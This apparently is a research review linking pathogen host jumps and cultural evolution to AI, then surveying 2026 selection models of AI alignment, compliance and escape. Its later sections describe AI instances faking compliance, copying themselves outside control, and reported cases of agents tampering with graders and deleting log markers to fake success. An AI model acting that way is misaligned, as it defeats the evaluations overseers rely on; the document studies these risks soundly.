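The rabbit virus, the trout virus and the finch bacterium can all fit the trade-off hypothesis if the rabbit virus started above its best level of virulence and the other two started below theirs. It is hard to tell which starting point is more common because investigators are more likely to notice harmful jumps. *Virulence evolution of a salmonid virus following a host jump* gives this as one reason why few increases in virulence have been recorded.

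The bias can be large. Suppose 100 pathogens establish themselves in new hosts, and half are too harmful to spread as well as they could, while the other half are too mild. Investigators notice 40 of the harmful ones and five of the mild ones, and every pathogen then evolves towards the level of harm at which it spreads best. The published record would contain 40 declines in harm and five increases, even though the two were equally common.

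Detection bias also affects tests of the trade-off hypothesis. Among viruses that have recently entered humans from other animals, very high virulence goes with a lower R0, as the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis also predicts that very mild viruses should spread poorly. Visher and colleagues review analyses that don't show this, and suggest that a virus causing a few mild infections may escape notice. That explanation is reasonable, but the prediction about mild viruses still lacks evidence.

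Even if we knew a pathogen's starting point in a new host, we couldn't predict how its virulence would change. It probably hasn't reached the point where it can spread better only by doing more harm, so its virulence could rise, fall or stay the same as it becomes more transmissible.

Chance also matters more early, when there are few infections. A variant may become common just because it infected someone who met many people, and a better variant may disappear because its host infected nobody. Selection grows stronger as infections multiply. Public health measures can change what it favours. Quarantining people with symptoms, for instance, may favour strains with milder or different symptoms. Visher and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict how a particular new pathogen will evolve, but that suppressing transmission early gives it less opportunity to evolve.

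### How often jumps succeed

It can be difficult for a virus to take hold in a new host even under favourable conditions. In *Hard to jump*, Ning, González-Tortuero and colleagues (2025) chose a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has a fairly broad range of hosts. They gave it the chance to adapt to five strains on which it had little or no effect and three that it could infect only moderately well, and kept three separate lines of the virus for each strain.

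None of the 15 lines facing the five resistant strains became significantly more harmful to them. The virus adapted to strains it could already infect, but becoming more harmful to one strain made it less able to infect others. The trout virus changed in a similar way when it became nearly harmless to salmon.

This experiment was too small to show that jumps are extremely rare. If each line had a 10% chance of success, all 15 would still fail about one time in five.

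Host jumps are nevertheless common over evolutionary time, because even a tiny chance of success adds up over millions of years of contact between species. In a survey cited in Longdon and colleagues' 2014 review, 93% of studies comparing the family trees of pathogens and their hosts found signs of past jumps. Some contacts are also more likely than others to lead to a jump. Rabies viruses in North American bats, for example, moved between closely related species more often than between distantly related ones.

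### The "Wuhan moment"

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought host jumps into the debate about AI in a PNAS paper. After discussing self-replication and uncontrolled evolution, they asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that selection had shaped the COVID-19 virus's lineage for transmission over hundreds of millions of years in bats and other animals, whereas AI has always been under human control. He originally wrote that selection had favoured "virulence" in these animals, but changed this to transmissibility after a reader pointed out that selection doesn't favour harm for its own sake.

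Müller and colleagues replied that Boudry had misread the comparison. They agree that the coronavirus evolved without human control and that AI may only be starting such a process. They meant that regulation could have constrained routes that people already knew. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to cause the next pandemic. He adds that banning markets in exotic animals would have reduced the risk without eliminating it.

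The evidence on host jumps somewhat supports Boudry's argument about spread. Spillovers often die out, and Ning and colleagues' virus failed to establish itself in resistant bacteria even with repeated opportunities. An AI system with no history of copying itself in an open environment may likewise be poorly equipped to start. But Visher and colleagues expect animal viruses to be poorly adapted to human transmission when they arrive, so even a long history in bats doesn't fully prepare a virus to spread among people.

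His argument also concerns transmission rather than harm. The fly virus has no known history of selection in the two species it killed fastest. By the same reasoning, an AI system that had some way to spread could do serious damage without having evolved to do so.

Müller and colleagues' argument about regulation requires less foresight than Boudry suggests. Governments can reduce contact between people and wild animals without knowing which virus will come next, and lowering the risk of a pandemic can be worthwhile even if some risk remains. The rabies findings also support the claim that investigators can identify riskier routes, but those findings come from reconstructing actual movements between species. Neither side cites a comparable estimate of how often AI systems move from controlled to uncontrolled copying.

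A reader commenting on Boudry's essay draws a more optimistic conclusion from host jumps. The reader argues that pathogens are typically most virulent just after a jump, and that selection would favour easy spread but act against harm in an AI closely tied to humans. The fly and trout viruses both count against the first claim, because a new infection can be mild and become more harmful later. The second claim holds only if harming people reduces the number of copies an AI system leaves.

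### Patterns that pass only between AI systems

That condition might fail if people played no part in the copying. *Persona Parasitology* considers patterns of text that pass directly from one AI system to another, for example through encoded conversations, and argues that these would face "no selection against virulence to humans". The essay calls it "pretty unclear" whether such patterns would become harmful, but cites the animal origin of many of the worst human pandemics as a reason to think they might.

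Pathogen theory partly supports the argument about selection. Killing a host doesn't reduce a pathogen's spread if that host would never have passed it on. But people who don't help transmit a harmful pattern could still select against it by shutting down the AI systems that carry it. Selection against harm would disappear only if they failed to notice the damage, couldn't trace it to the pattern or couldn't remove the copies.

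The argument from pandemics is weaker. A lack of selection against harm does not amount to selection for it. The trout lineage, for example, became less deadly to salmon after it stopped depending on them as hosts. The worst pandemics are also a biased sample, because they leave out animal viruses that infect people with little effect. Those pandemics happened because the viruses could spread from person to person, whereas a pattern that passed only between AI systems would be more like a spillover, harming people who didn't pass it on.

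The closest AI counterpart to a host jump would be a pattern moving from one language model to another and affecting users of both. *Persona Parasitology* cites reports of such movement. A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that new cases largely stopped appearing at scale when GPT-4o, the OpenAI model most associated with them, went out of use. That would suggest the behaviour came from the model's training rather than from a pattern that could move between models. Neither the essay nor the comment provides systematic data. They cite no experiment that measured the harm from one pattern across many related models, as Longdon and colleagues did with flies, and no dated collection of patterns comparable to the archive of trout viruses.

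## How ideas spread in human culture and in AI-written text

A pattern of text that moves between chatbot users is in some ways more like a recipe or a rumour than a virus, because people can edit it, combine it with other text or decline to pass it on. Cultural evolution, the study of how information changes as people learn it from one another, offers an alternative to the comparison with pathogens.

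*Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's mathematics to two 1973 papers by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. Public claims that genes determine intelligence had prompted the two geneticists to work out how far learning could explain why relatives resemble each other.

### Who learns from whom

People inherit genes only from their parents, but they learn from many other people. Cultural transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, oblique when they learn from unrelated adults, and horizontal when people learn from their peers.

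How a trait spreads affects how much its success depends on the welfare of the people who have it. Suppose ten people with a certain habit raise eight children, while ten people without it raise ten. If children learn the habit only from their parents, eight people in the next generation will have it, and it will eventually die out. But if the original ten first persuade five friends to adopt it, the fifteen will raise twelve children with the habit. It then spreads, even though it reduces the number of children each person raises by as much as before.

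*Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* reports the same effect in a fuller model, where a trait that lowers fertility but improves survival can spread to a whole population under some modes of transmission. As with pathogens, horizontal transmission removes only one penalty for harm, so a habit that killed people before they could pass it on would still disappear.

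According to *Context congruence*, horizontally transmitted traits also change faster and do not last as long as vertically transmitted ones. Its experiments suggest one reason, which is that people tend to teach novices what they learned from experts and share with peers what they learned from peers, so a trait tends to keep spreading by the route it started on.

All three routes occur in AI systems. A fine-tuned model inherits traits from its parent model, a developer may train a new model on text that unrelated models wrote, and users trade prompts with each other. A traded prompt can spread even if it harms its users, provided they pass it on before they stop using it.

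### Which variants people copy

Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, added psychology to these models from 1978. They distinguished guided variation, in which people change what they have learned before passing it on, from biased transmission, in which people choose which variant to copy. People may choose a variant because of its own qualities, such as a recipe's taste (content bias), or because the people who use it seem successful or respected (prestige bias).

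*Conformity in mate choice* sets out Boyd and Richerson's definition of conformity, under which a conformist is more likely to adopt the majority behaviour than someone who copies a random person. Adopting a common behaviour isn't enough to count as conformity, because someone who copies at random will usually do that too.

Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, use a model in which each learner observes three randomly chosen people. If all three have the same variant, the learner adopts it. If two of the three have variant A, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, and if only one has it, with probability 1/3 − *D*/3. *D* measures the strength of conformity, and zero means random copying. When there are only two variants and a share *p* of people have A, the share in the next generation is:

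p′ = p + *D*p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Suppose that 60% of people have A, *D* is 0.5, and each learner observes three people. Then 21.6% of learners see A in all three, and all of these learners adopt it. Another 43.2% see A in two and adopt it five times in six, while 28.8% see it in one and adopt it one time in six. A's share rises to 62.4% after one generation and about 91% after eight, although A is no better than the alternative.

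Conformity makes a rare variant rarer. With the same *D*, a variant held by 1% of people falls to about 0.5% in one generation. A 10% advantage in copying, which carried a variant from 1% to half the population in the earlier example, would not make up for that loss. With three or more variants, Denton and colleagues prove that the initially most common one takes over, even if it starts at only 40%. Conformity therefore makes it hard for a new harmful trait to get started, but also hard to remove one that is already common.

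It is hard to tell from popularity alone which bias made something popular. Denton and colleagues describe a study of baby names in which either conformity or a content bias could explain the common boys' names from earlier decades, and the data couldn't show which. Popularity figures for AI models have the same problem. Users may choose the leading model because others use it or because they all like the same feature.

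### Copying or rebuilding

In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has its own replicators, which he called memes. A tune or a catchphrase copies itself from mind to mind, and on this view it can succeed, like a pathogen, by being good at spreading, whether or not it helps the people who carry it.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber challenged this view in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000), arguing that a chain of near-identical versions, each causing the next, can arise without copying. If someone draws a slightly lopsided five-pointed star and asks a friend to reproduce it, the friend recognises a star and draws one from memory, probably without the lopsidedness. After a hundred people have done this in turn, the drawing is still a star because everyone already knew what a star looked like. Sperber therefore held that the stability of a cultural item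 needs an explanation, and that faithful copying doesn't provide one.

Sperber's followers use the term "cultural attractors" for the forms that such changes tend towards. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, contrast this "Parisian" school with the "Californian" school of Boyd and Richerson, which gives selection a larger role. The schools differ partly in emphasis. Scott-Phillips reports that both accept that people reconstruct ideas, but the Parisians think any causal explanation of culture must include this reconstruction, and most Californian models leave it out.

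Shared biases can produce a common form without any selection. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with words for quantities. Some of these words are "monotone", which roughly means that adding more things can't switch them from true to false and back again. "At least three" is monotone, unlike "an even number of". Small neural networks learn monotone words more easily. The researchers started with random meanings and had each generation of ten networks learn from the previous generation. Over 300 generations, under many settings, the words became almost perfectly monotone.

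*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a proof by Griffiths and Kalish about chains of learners who use the rules of probability to combine what they observe with their prior expectations. The chain's output comes to reflect those expectations, no matter how the chain begins.

If thousands of conversations with one chatbot produce similar characters, the similarity may come from the model's weights, without anything having spread between users. The commenter on *Persona Parasitology* who blamed GPT-4o's training in effect made Sperber's argument.

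### The telephone game with language models

Psychologists study these biases with transmission chains, in which each person retells what the previous person said, as in the game of telephone. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield adapted the method to ChatGPT, using texts from earlier experiments on people. As Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) recount in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, the model had human-like biases, such as a tendency to keep gender stereotypes and negative information. A 2023 review by Brinkmann and colleagues called the wider subject "machine culture", meaning culture that machines generate or mediate.

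In their study of stories, Perez, Léger and colleagues followed a single chain of 50 retellings, and they called their results preliminary. The story sometimes stayed the same from one retelling to the next and sometimes changed abruptly, but its meaning stayed similar from about the 14th retelling to the 41st. The word "magic" remained almost throughout.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* was much larger. Six models each received 20 texts and three tasks: to rephrase the text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it. The researchers ran five chains of 50 steps for every combination, or 1,800 chains in all. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and then fitted a line relating its final value to its initial one:

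final value = *I* + *s* × initial value

If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeated chains approach a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), which Perez and colleagues call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. For example, if *I* is 30 and *s* is 0.4, the attractor's position is 50 and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 100 ends the first chain at 70 and the second at 58, while one that starts at 20 rises to 38 and then about 45.

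Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this measure. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which quickly fell to almost zero, and for the task of continuing a text, which left the models most freedom. The attractor's position also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts and GPT-4o-mini to lengthen them. A model's first output did not always predict how its texts would differ from another model's after many generations. In one comparison, Mistral 7B's first output was less toxic than that of Llama 3 8B, but after nine generations Llama's texts were much less toxic.

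However, this measure of strength can rate an attractor as perfectly strong even when the final values are widely scattered, because *s* is zero whenever the final values are unrelated to the initial ones. Strong attraction in open-ended tasks may therefore mean partly that the texts no longer depended on their starting points. For positivity, the two Llama models' texts ended up in two separate clusters, which a single fixed point describes poorly.

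### How far texts drift

More recent studies have run longer chains and tracked specific facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrote off a car. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined, and in the version from the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

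That chain went through Thai. On average, news articles lost facts about five times as fast through Thai as through French, although the margins of error were wide. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words) reduced the drift.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran chains of 100 retellings with Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating each chain 100 times. At every step, they gave the model a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

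| Measure | At the start | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and details in a news story | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of that story | 195 words | About 50 words |
| Range of certainty across ten texts, on a scale of 0–10 | 4.81 | 0.60 |
| Viewpoints in a discussion of data privacy | 3 | 0.91 |
| Emotional intensity of the most emotional post, on a scale of 1–7 | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Most of the factual loss occurred in the first 20 steps, after which the story was fairly stable. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedges disappeared after a single step. Ghafouri and Ferrara measured certainty directly and found that it converged instead of always rising. Cautious texts became more assertive, assertive ones became more cautious, and all ten ended up near 4.4 on the ten-point scale.

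The size of these losses depends on the set-up. The model was told to share the important parts, which encourages shortening, so the story would probably have lost less length and fewer facts if the instruction had been to repeat everything. The facts also came from one invented article, and all the chains used the same model. The convergence in certainty is harder to explain by shortening, because the more certain texts became less certain and the less certain texts became more so.

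Different models may well settle on different wording. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rephrase sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most probable next word, it usually ended up repeating a short cycle of sentences. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen 2.5 alternated between "begin" and "start", while Llama 3.1 alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". When the models chose words more randomly, they produced many more distinct sentences, so retelling by AI doesn't always make text more uniform.

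### Adding selection to the chain

In most of these experiments each text had exactly one successor, so no text could leave more copies than another. The selection term in the Price equation was therefore zero, and all the change came from the term for differences between parent and copy. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the study of stories also had no selection, much like the neutral version of their own market experiment.

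Guo, Wu and Yiu compared chains with and without selection. They had a model write 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, had that copy write the next 50,000, and continued for ten generations. Without selection, rare forms disappeared first. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly survived to the tenth.

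The researchers also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings took similar forms. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. In a second version of the experiment, they discarded a random 30% of passages in each generation, which made almost no difference to the final score (0.33). In a third version, they discarded the 30% that another model rated worst at conveying information, and the final score was 0.48.

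Selection for useful text thus preserved structure that drift would have destroyed, and the random version rules out the smaller number of passages as a sufficient explanation. Irregular verbs still declined by 15%, however, so selection didn't completely overcome the models' biases. Guo and colleagues used models with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest systems.

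Ghafouri and Ferrara tested competition between arguments within one text. They wrote passages containing four arguments about building apartments or about hosting a controversial speaker at a university. Two were of a kind that people usually find strong, and two were weaker. After 100 retellings, the strong arguments kept 25% of their key concepts and the weak ones 14%. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

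When each argument appeared alone, its strength made little difference to how much of it survived. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its concepts alone but only 14% in competition. An argument's survival therefore depended on the arguments around it as well as on its own content. This result is tentative because there were only eight arguments, and the difference between how much weak and strong arguments lost in competition was not statistically significant.

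### Where cultural models fit better

In most pathogen models, strains reproduce unchanged except for occasional mutations, which arise whether or not they would help the pathogen. Text changes almost every time it is passed on, and in particular directions. When a user rewrites a prompt to make it work better, this is guided variation, which can change a population faster than selection among random errors. A language model that retells a text also changes it in particular directions, though not necessarily useful ones.

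Text also recombines more freely than most pathogens do. In the other experiments by Perez, Léger and colleagues, ten models each received stories from their neighbours and wrote new ones, for ten generations. The stories became more alike, fastest when every model received stories from all the others. Recombination matters for the trade-off between spread and harm because it can separate traits that happen to occur together. If one sentence of a prompt makes it popular and another misleads users, someone can delete only the second. Recombination can't help if the same feature causes both the popularity and the harm, as when people like a chatbot because it flatters them.

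People can also reject an idea or stop using a chatbot, whereas a virus doesn't need its host's agreement. This choice protects them only if they can recognise the harm. When Ghafouri and Ferrara showed people either the original texts or versions that had gone through 100 retellings, readers found the retold versions more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Readers who could choose might well prefer the retold version, even though it informed them less.

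### No general law of harm

Models of cultural evolution predict less about harm than models of pathogens do. In pathogen theory, harm can limit spread by shortening infections, but cultural evolution has no equivalent rule. A belief can damage its holders for decades while they keep teaching it to others, or it can damage only people who don't hold it. Fogarty and colleagues mention harmful social norms that persist strongly and attitudes such as vaccine hesitancy, but cultural evolution theory doesn't predict how harmful such traits will become.

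*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that many cultural models also assume rules of learning and infer a trait's fitness from how its frequency changes, rather than defining fitness in advance. If researchers know how strongly users prefer flattering assistants, such a model can estimate how quickly flattery will spread. It can't predict whether more harmful flattery will spread faster or slower than mild flattery, because that depends on how users respond to the harm.

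For AI, pathogen theory's advantage here is smaller than it seems. Its prediction also depends on a measured relationship between harm and transmission, and Acevedo and colleagues found too little data to establish the shape of that relationship even for pathogens. Neither kind of theory helps much with harm that doesn't spread by infection or imitation. If a model's training produces a harmful behaviour afresh in every conversation, blocking transmission between users won't make it rarer, so developers would have to change the model.

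## Mathematical models of selection acting on AI

Several papers from 2026 apply the mathematics of selection to AI systems. In these models, people are part of the environment, and how they respond to an AI system affects how many copies of it are made. The most detailed is *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published in November by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT. It models when selection favours AI that helps people, given that helping uses resources the AI could otherwise use to copy itself.

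### Helping people as insurance

The population in Lo and Zhao's model consists of AI instances, each with enough computing power to run one copy of a standard model. An instance earns resources such as revenue and attention. A self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more copies, while an aligned instance uses a fraction *c* of them for a service to people, such as public health work. "Aligned" describes only what the instance does, not any goal it might have. Instances that follow the same policy form a lineage, and the policy sets the share *f* of them that are aligned. One generation is a cycle of training and deployment that lasts three months to a year.

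In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves *m* copies and an aligned one leaves *m*(1 − *c*). If every generation were normal, self-directed lineages would always outcompete aligned ones. But instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault, hardware shortage or shutdown can affect them all at once. These shocks occur in a fraction *p* of generations. People then restore aligned instances with probability *s* and self-directed ones with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately people direct their help to aligned instances. Each instance that people restore leaves *h*_H copies. A lineage may also be able to restore itself, which adds *h*_A copies per instance.

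Because growth compounds, a lineage that doubles nineteen times and then loses everything has nothing left. Lo and Zhao therefore measure success by the average logarithm of growth:

*I*(*f*) = *p* ln[(1 − *s*)*h*_H + *h*_A + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*_H] + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *fc*)]

The first bracket is the lineage's growth factor during a shock, which rises with the aligned share if people target accurately. The second is its growth factor in a normal generation, which falls as the aligned share rises.

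In one of the paper's numerical cases, shocks hit 5% of generations, full alignment reduces growth by 10% outside shocks, people target perfectly, and the lineage can't restore itself. With *m* = 2 and *h*_H = 1, the growth factor is *f* in a shock and 2(1 − 0.1*f*) otherwise. The table follows four lineages through 20 generations that include one shock.

| Aligned share | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a shock | Final copies per original instance |
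|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ×2.00 | ×0 | 0 |
| 10% | ×1.98 | ×0.10 | 43,000 |
| 50% | ×1.90 | ×0.50 | 99,000 |
| 100% | ×1.80 | ×1.00 | 71,000 |

The fully self-directed lineage leaves the most copies in an average generation, but the first shock destroys it. At the best share, the benefit of slightly more alignment in shocks equals its cost in normal times:

*p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)*c*/(1 − *fc*)

This simplifies to *f* = *p*/*c*, or 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. Alignment works like an insurance premium, though no instance needs to foresee a shock or care about people.

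Selection favours alignment only because people prefer to restore the instances that helped them. If they restored instances at random (*s* = 1/2), alignment would still carry a 10% penalty but give no advantage in a shock, so selection would eliminate it. This holds even if aligned AI makes humanity richer and better able to restore AI systems, because self-directed rivals would benefit just as much.

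Ordinary payment can achieve the same result without shocks. If people also reward the instances they favour in normal generations, full alignment wins once the extra reward it earns offsets its disadvantage. With perfect targeting, a reward worth 10% of normal growth is enough. The insurance argument therefore matters most for services that nobody pays for adequately, which may include many that protect the public.

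### When the insurance fails

Without such rewards, the share of aligned instances that selection favours is:

*f** = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*_A/*h*_H)/(2*s* − 1)

If the result is negative, selection favours no alignment. The second term is the loss from inaccurate targeting, which gives self-directed instances some of the protection without their being aligned. In the example, the aligned share falls from 50% with perfect targeting to 38% when people are right 90% of the time, 18% at 80%, and zero at about 74%. If shocks hit only 2% of generations, people must be right more than 86% of the time to sustain any alignment.

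The third term is the effect of self-restoration. An AI lineage that can restart itself from backups needs less human goodwill. Even with perfect targeting, alignment disappears from the example once the lineage can restore itself 53% as well as people can. If the lineage must use its own resources for backups, the change is abrupt. Each unit of resources it spends on helping people yields ten units of restoration, so selection favours alignment until a unit spent on backups yields more than ten, after which it favours no alignment.

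A growing AI population can also weaken the insurance by diluting human help. Suppose people can restore 1,000 copies after a shock, and each instance can restore 0.1 copies by itself. With 1,000 instances, selection favours 40% alignment. With 5,000, each instance's share of human help is a fifth as large, and selection favours only 2.5% alignment. Alignment disappears at about 5,300 instances, even if the technology and the accuracy of targeting stay the same. Shocks can bring alignment back for a time by shrinking the AI population, but if that population can keep growing without human help, alignment eventually disappears permanently.

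These results assume that instances in a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't, but copies of the same model may behave alike. Lo and Zhao also analyse the extreme case in which every instance does the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either full alignment or none. In the example, it still favours full alignment if the lineage depends entirely on people, but it now favours none once the lineage can restore itself about 16% as well as people can.

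### Who does the checking?

Accurate targeting requires someone to find out what AI systems did and direct help accordingly. The model divides people into those who do this work, which puts them at a disadvantage, and those who restore AI systems at random. If aligned AI benefits both groups equally, targeting is a public good, so people who don't contribute still benefit. They therefore do better than those who do the work, and gradually replace them. Targeting becomes less accurate until selection no longer favours any alignment.

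Targeting can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit, but only if enough people take part. In the example, more than 49% of people must target before any AI alignment evolves, even if they never make mistakes. Below that level no AI is aligned, so targeting brings no reward.

The model treats targeting as a trait that people inherit, so its prediction that targeting will die out is hard to apply. In practice, companies and regulators would do much of the checking, and companies can charge for it while regulators can fund it from taxes. But the incentive problem doesn't depend on inheritance, because a customer who carefully tests AI products and rejects bad ones also improves the market for customers who test nothing.

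### Penalties and the appearance of compliance

People can also directly penalise systems they judge to be self-directed, by refusing to deploy, fund or copy them. Lo and Zhao compare four ways an AI type can respond. It can remain self-directed, comply (which reduces its growth by 10%), appear compliant while remaining self-directed (15%), or copy itself outside human control (20%). In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of self-directed instances and 10% of compliant ones. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of a self-directed type's growth with no penalty.

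| Reduction in copies | Self-directed | Compliant | Appears compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selection favours compliance only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, accepting the penalty reduces growth less than complying does. Above it, compliant systems lose too much growth when evaluators penalise them by mistake. At a 90% penalty, wrongly penalising one compliant instance in ten reduces the type's growth by 9%, in addition to the growth lost by complying.

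This result assumes that imitating compliance always works. If evaluators caught imitators as often as they wrongly penalised compliant systems, compliance would beat imitation at every penalty level, because it is less burdensome. At a 90% penalty, imitation wins only if evaluators catch fewer than about 4% of imitators. Severe penalties therefore backfire only if imitators pass the test more reliably than systems that behave well. This could happen when an AI adapts to the test itself.

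AI agents sometimes focus on how they are graded instead of on the assigned task. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a companion paper by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task. Investigators found that the agents directed much of their activity towards understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. The model concerns which agents leave more copies, and the incident doesn't show that agents like these do.

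Strong penalties look more promising in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026), which uses a simpler model. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to people, while misaligned variants keep everything. Misaligned variants spread if their expected loss from penalties is smaller than the share that aligned variants give up. Suppose aligned variants give up 10%, and monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 40% of the resources of those they catch. The expected loss is 20%, so misaligned variants die out. A harsher penalty can only help in this model, because misaligned variants can't spend resources on avoiding detection.

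But if the monitors are AI systems drawn from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread. In this example, these variants take over once they make up more than half of the population.

Alignment that depends on penalties can also erode when the penalties end. Lo and Zhao consider a case in which people then restore AI instances at random and alignment lowers fitness by 5%. After 50 generations, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8% of its starting value.

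### How fast selection works

Selection may take a long time to produce the outcomes these models predict. In the insurance example, the half-aligned lineage outgrows the fully aligned one by only about 1.7% per generation. If it starts at 1% of its rival's size, it needs on average at least ln 100/0.0167, or about 276, generations to catch up. Even if each generation lasts only three months, that is 69 years, and developers could redesign both lineages long before then.

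*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, another companion paper, compares selection with faster ways of changing. Lo and Zhao imagine a population adapted to an environment that suddenly changes. Individuals choose between two actions, and the change raises the best proportion choosing the first from 40% to 60%. Only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

Under Darwinian evolution, the population adapts only as the rare adapted lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian evolution, learning also closes 10% of the remaining gap for the rest of the population in each generation. Under agent-directed evolution, agents try altered versions, each of which closes a further random part of the gap, up to half, and keep the best one.

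| Mechanism | Generations until the growth lost to poor adaptation falls by 99% |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one altered version per generation | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten altered versions per generation | 3.9 |

The ranking by speed depends on how well individuals learn. If learning closes only 1% of the gap per generation, Lamarckian evolution takes 223 generations, longer than Darwinian evolution. The comparison also assumes that every altered version is an improvement, which favours agent-directed evolution.

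Faster adaptation doesn't help if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the environment favours 60% but the evaluator rewards 50%. Agents that search and learn will approach 50% as quickly as they would have approached 60% under a correct evaluator, and producing more versions speeds this up. Their scores keep improving as they do. The population can still recover through selection on real results, because the rare lineage at 60% grows about 2% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage needs about 450 generations to reach half the population.

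Lo and Zhao give a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents. Its developers used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers instead of fixing the problem.

### Selecting on test scores

A test can also favour deception when AI systems design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models such systems, with people deciding how much computing power each one receives. Average fitness need not rise in this model, because a successful system may design poor successors. But average fitness approaches the highest level any design can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself.

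If deceiving human evaluators gets a system copied more than its real ability alone would, selection favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. This would remove the reward for misleading a judge, but systems can cheat automated tests too, as the coding agent that removed the log markers did.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models alignment tests in more detail. Each simulated AI model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one value for its effect on the model's alignment test score and another for the good or harm it does in use. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores have more offspring, which inherit their beliefs. Harm in use never reduces the number of offspring, so the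 test is the only protection against it.

In the simplest version, the outcome depended mainly on how closely test scores tracked real value. The share of beliefs in the final population that were deceptive fell from 35% with no correlation between the two to zero with perfect correlation. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed this share, which stayed between 19% and 21%, because without mutation, selection could only choose among the models present at the start.

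Eicher then drew beliefs from a helpful, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. Even when only 10% came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. Comparing these figures exaggerates the effect of selection, because the 10% covers only the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes any belief that raises scores and does harm. Some beliefs in the other clusters fit that description from the start.

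Under strong selection, the average test score was 0.96 when offspring could also acquire new beliefs by mutation, compared with 0.70 when they couldn't. But with mutation, real value was slightly negative under weak selection and a little lower under strong selection. A developer who saw only the high scores would have concluded that the models were well aligned.

Eicher also tried improving the test. Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs reduced real value by 0.060, on a scale where the helpful beliefs average 0.7. Making the evaluators gradually better at recognising value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation reduced that share by 8.7 points and raised real value by 0.122, without significantly lowering test scores.

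Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. But the simulation didn't test the measures in pairs, so its results don't establish that all three are necessary. The simulation also built in the evaluators' improvement as an assumption, by raising the correlation between score and value over time. Achieving that improvement with real models is a separate problem.

### Harm limits AI only while AI needs people

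In the basic R0 model of disease, a strain that kills its host can no longer spread from that host, so selection can favour a milder strain. In Lo and Zhao's model, self-directed AI harms the human population as a whole, and if people become less able to restore AI, every lineage is affected equally. A harmful lineage is at a disadvantage only if people identify it and withhold help. Levin objected to the avirulence hypothesis on the grounds that a strain gains no advantage from restraint that benefits its rivals equally, and this objection therefore applies here too.

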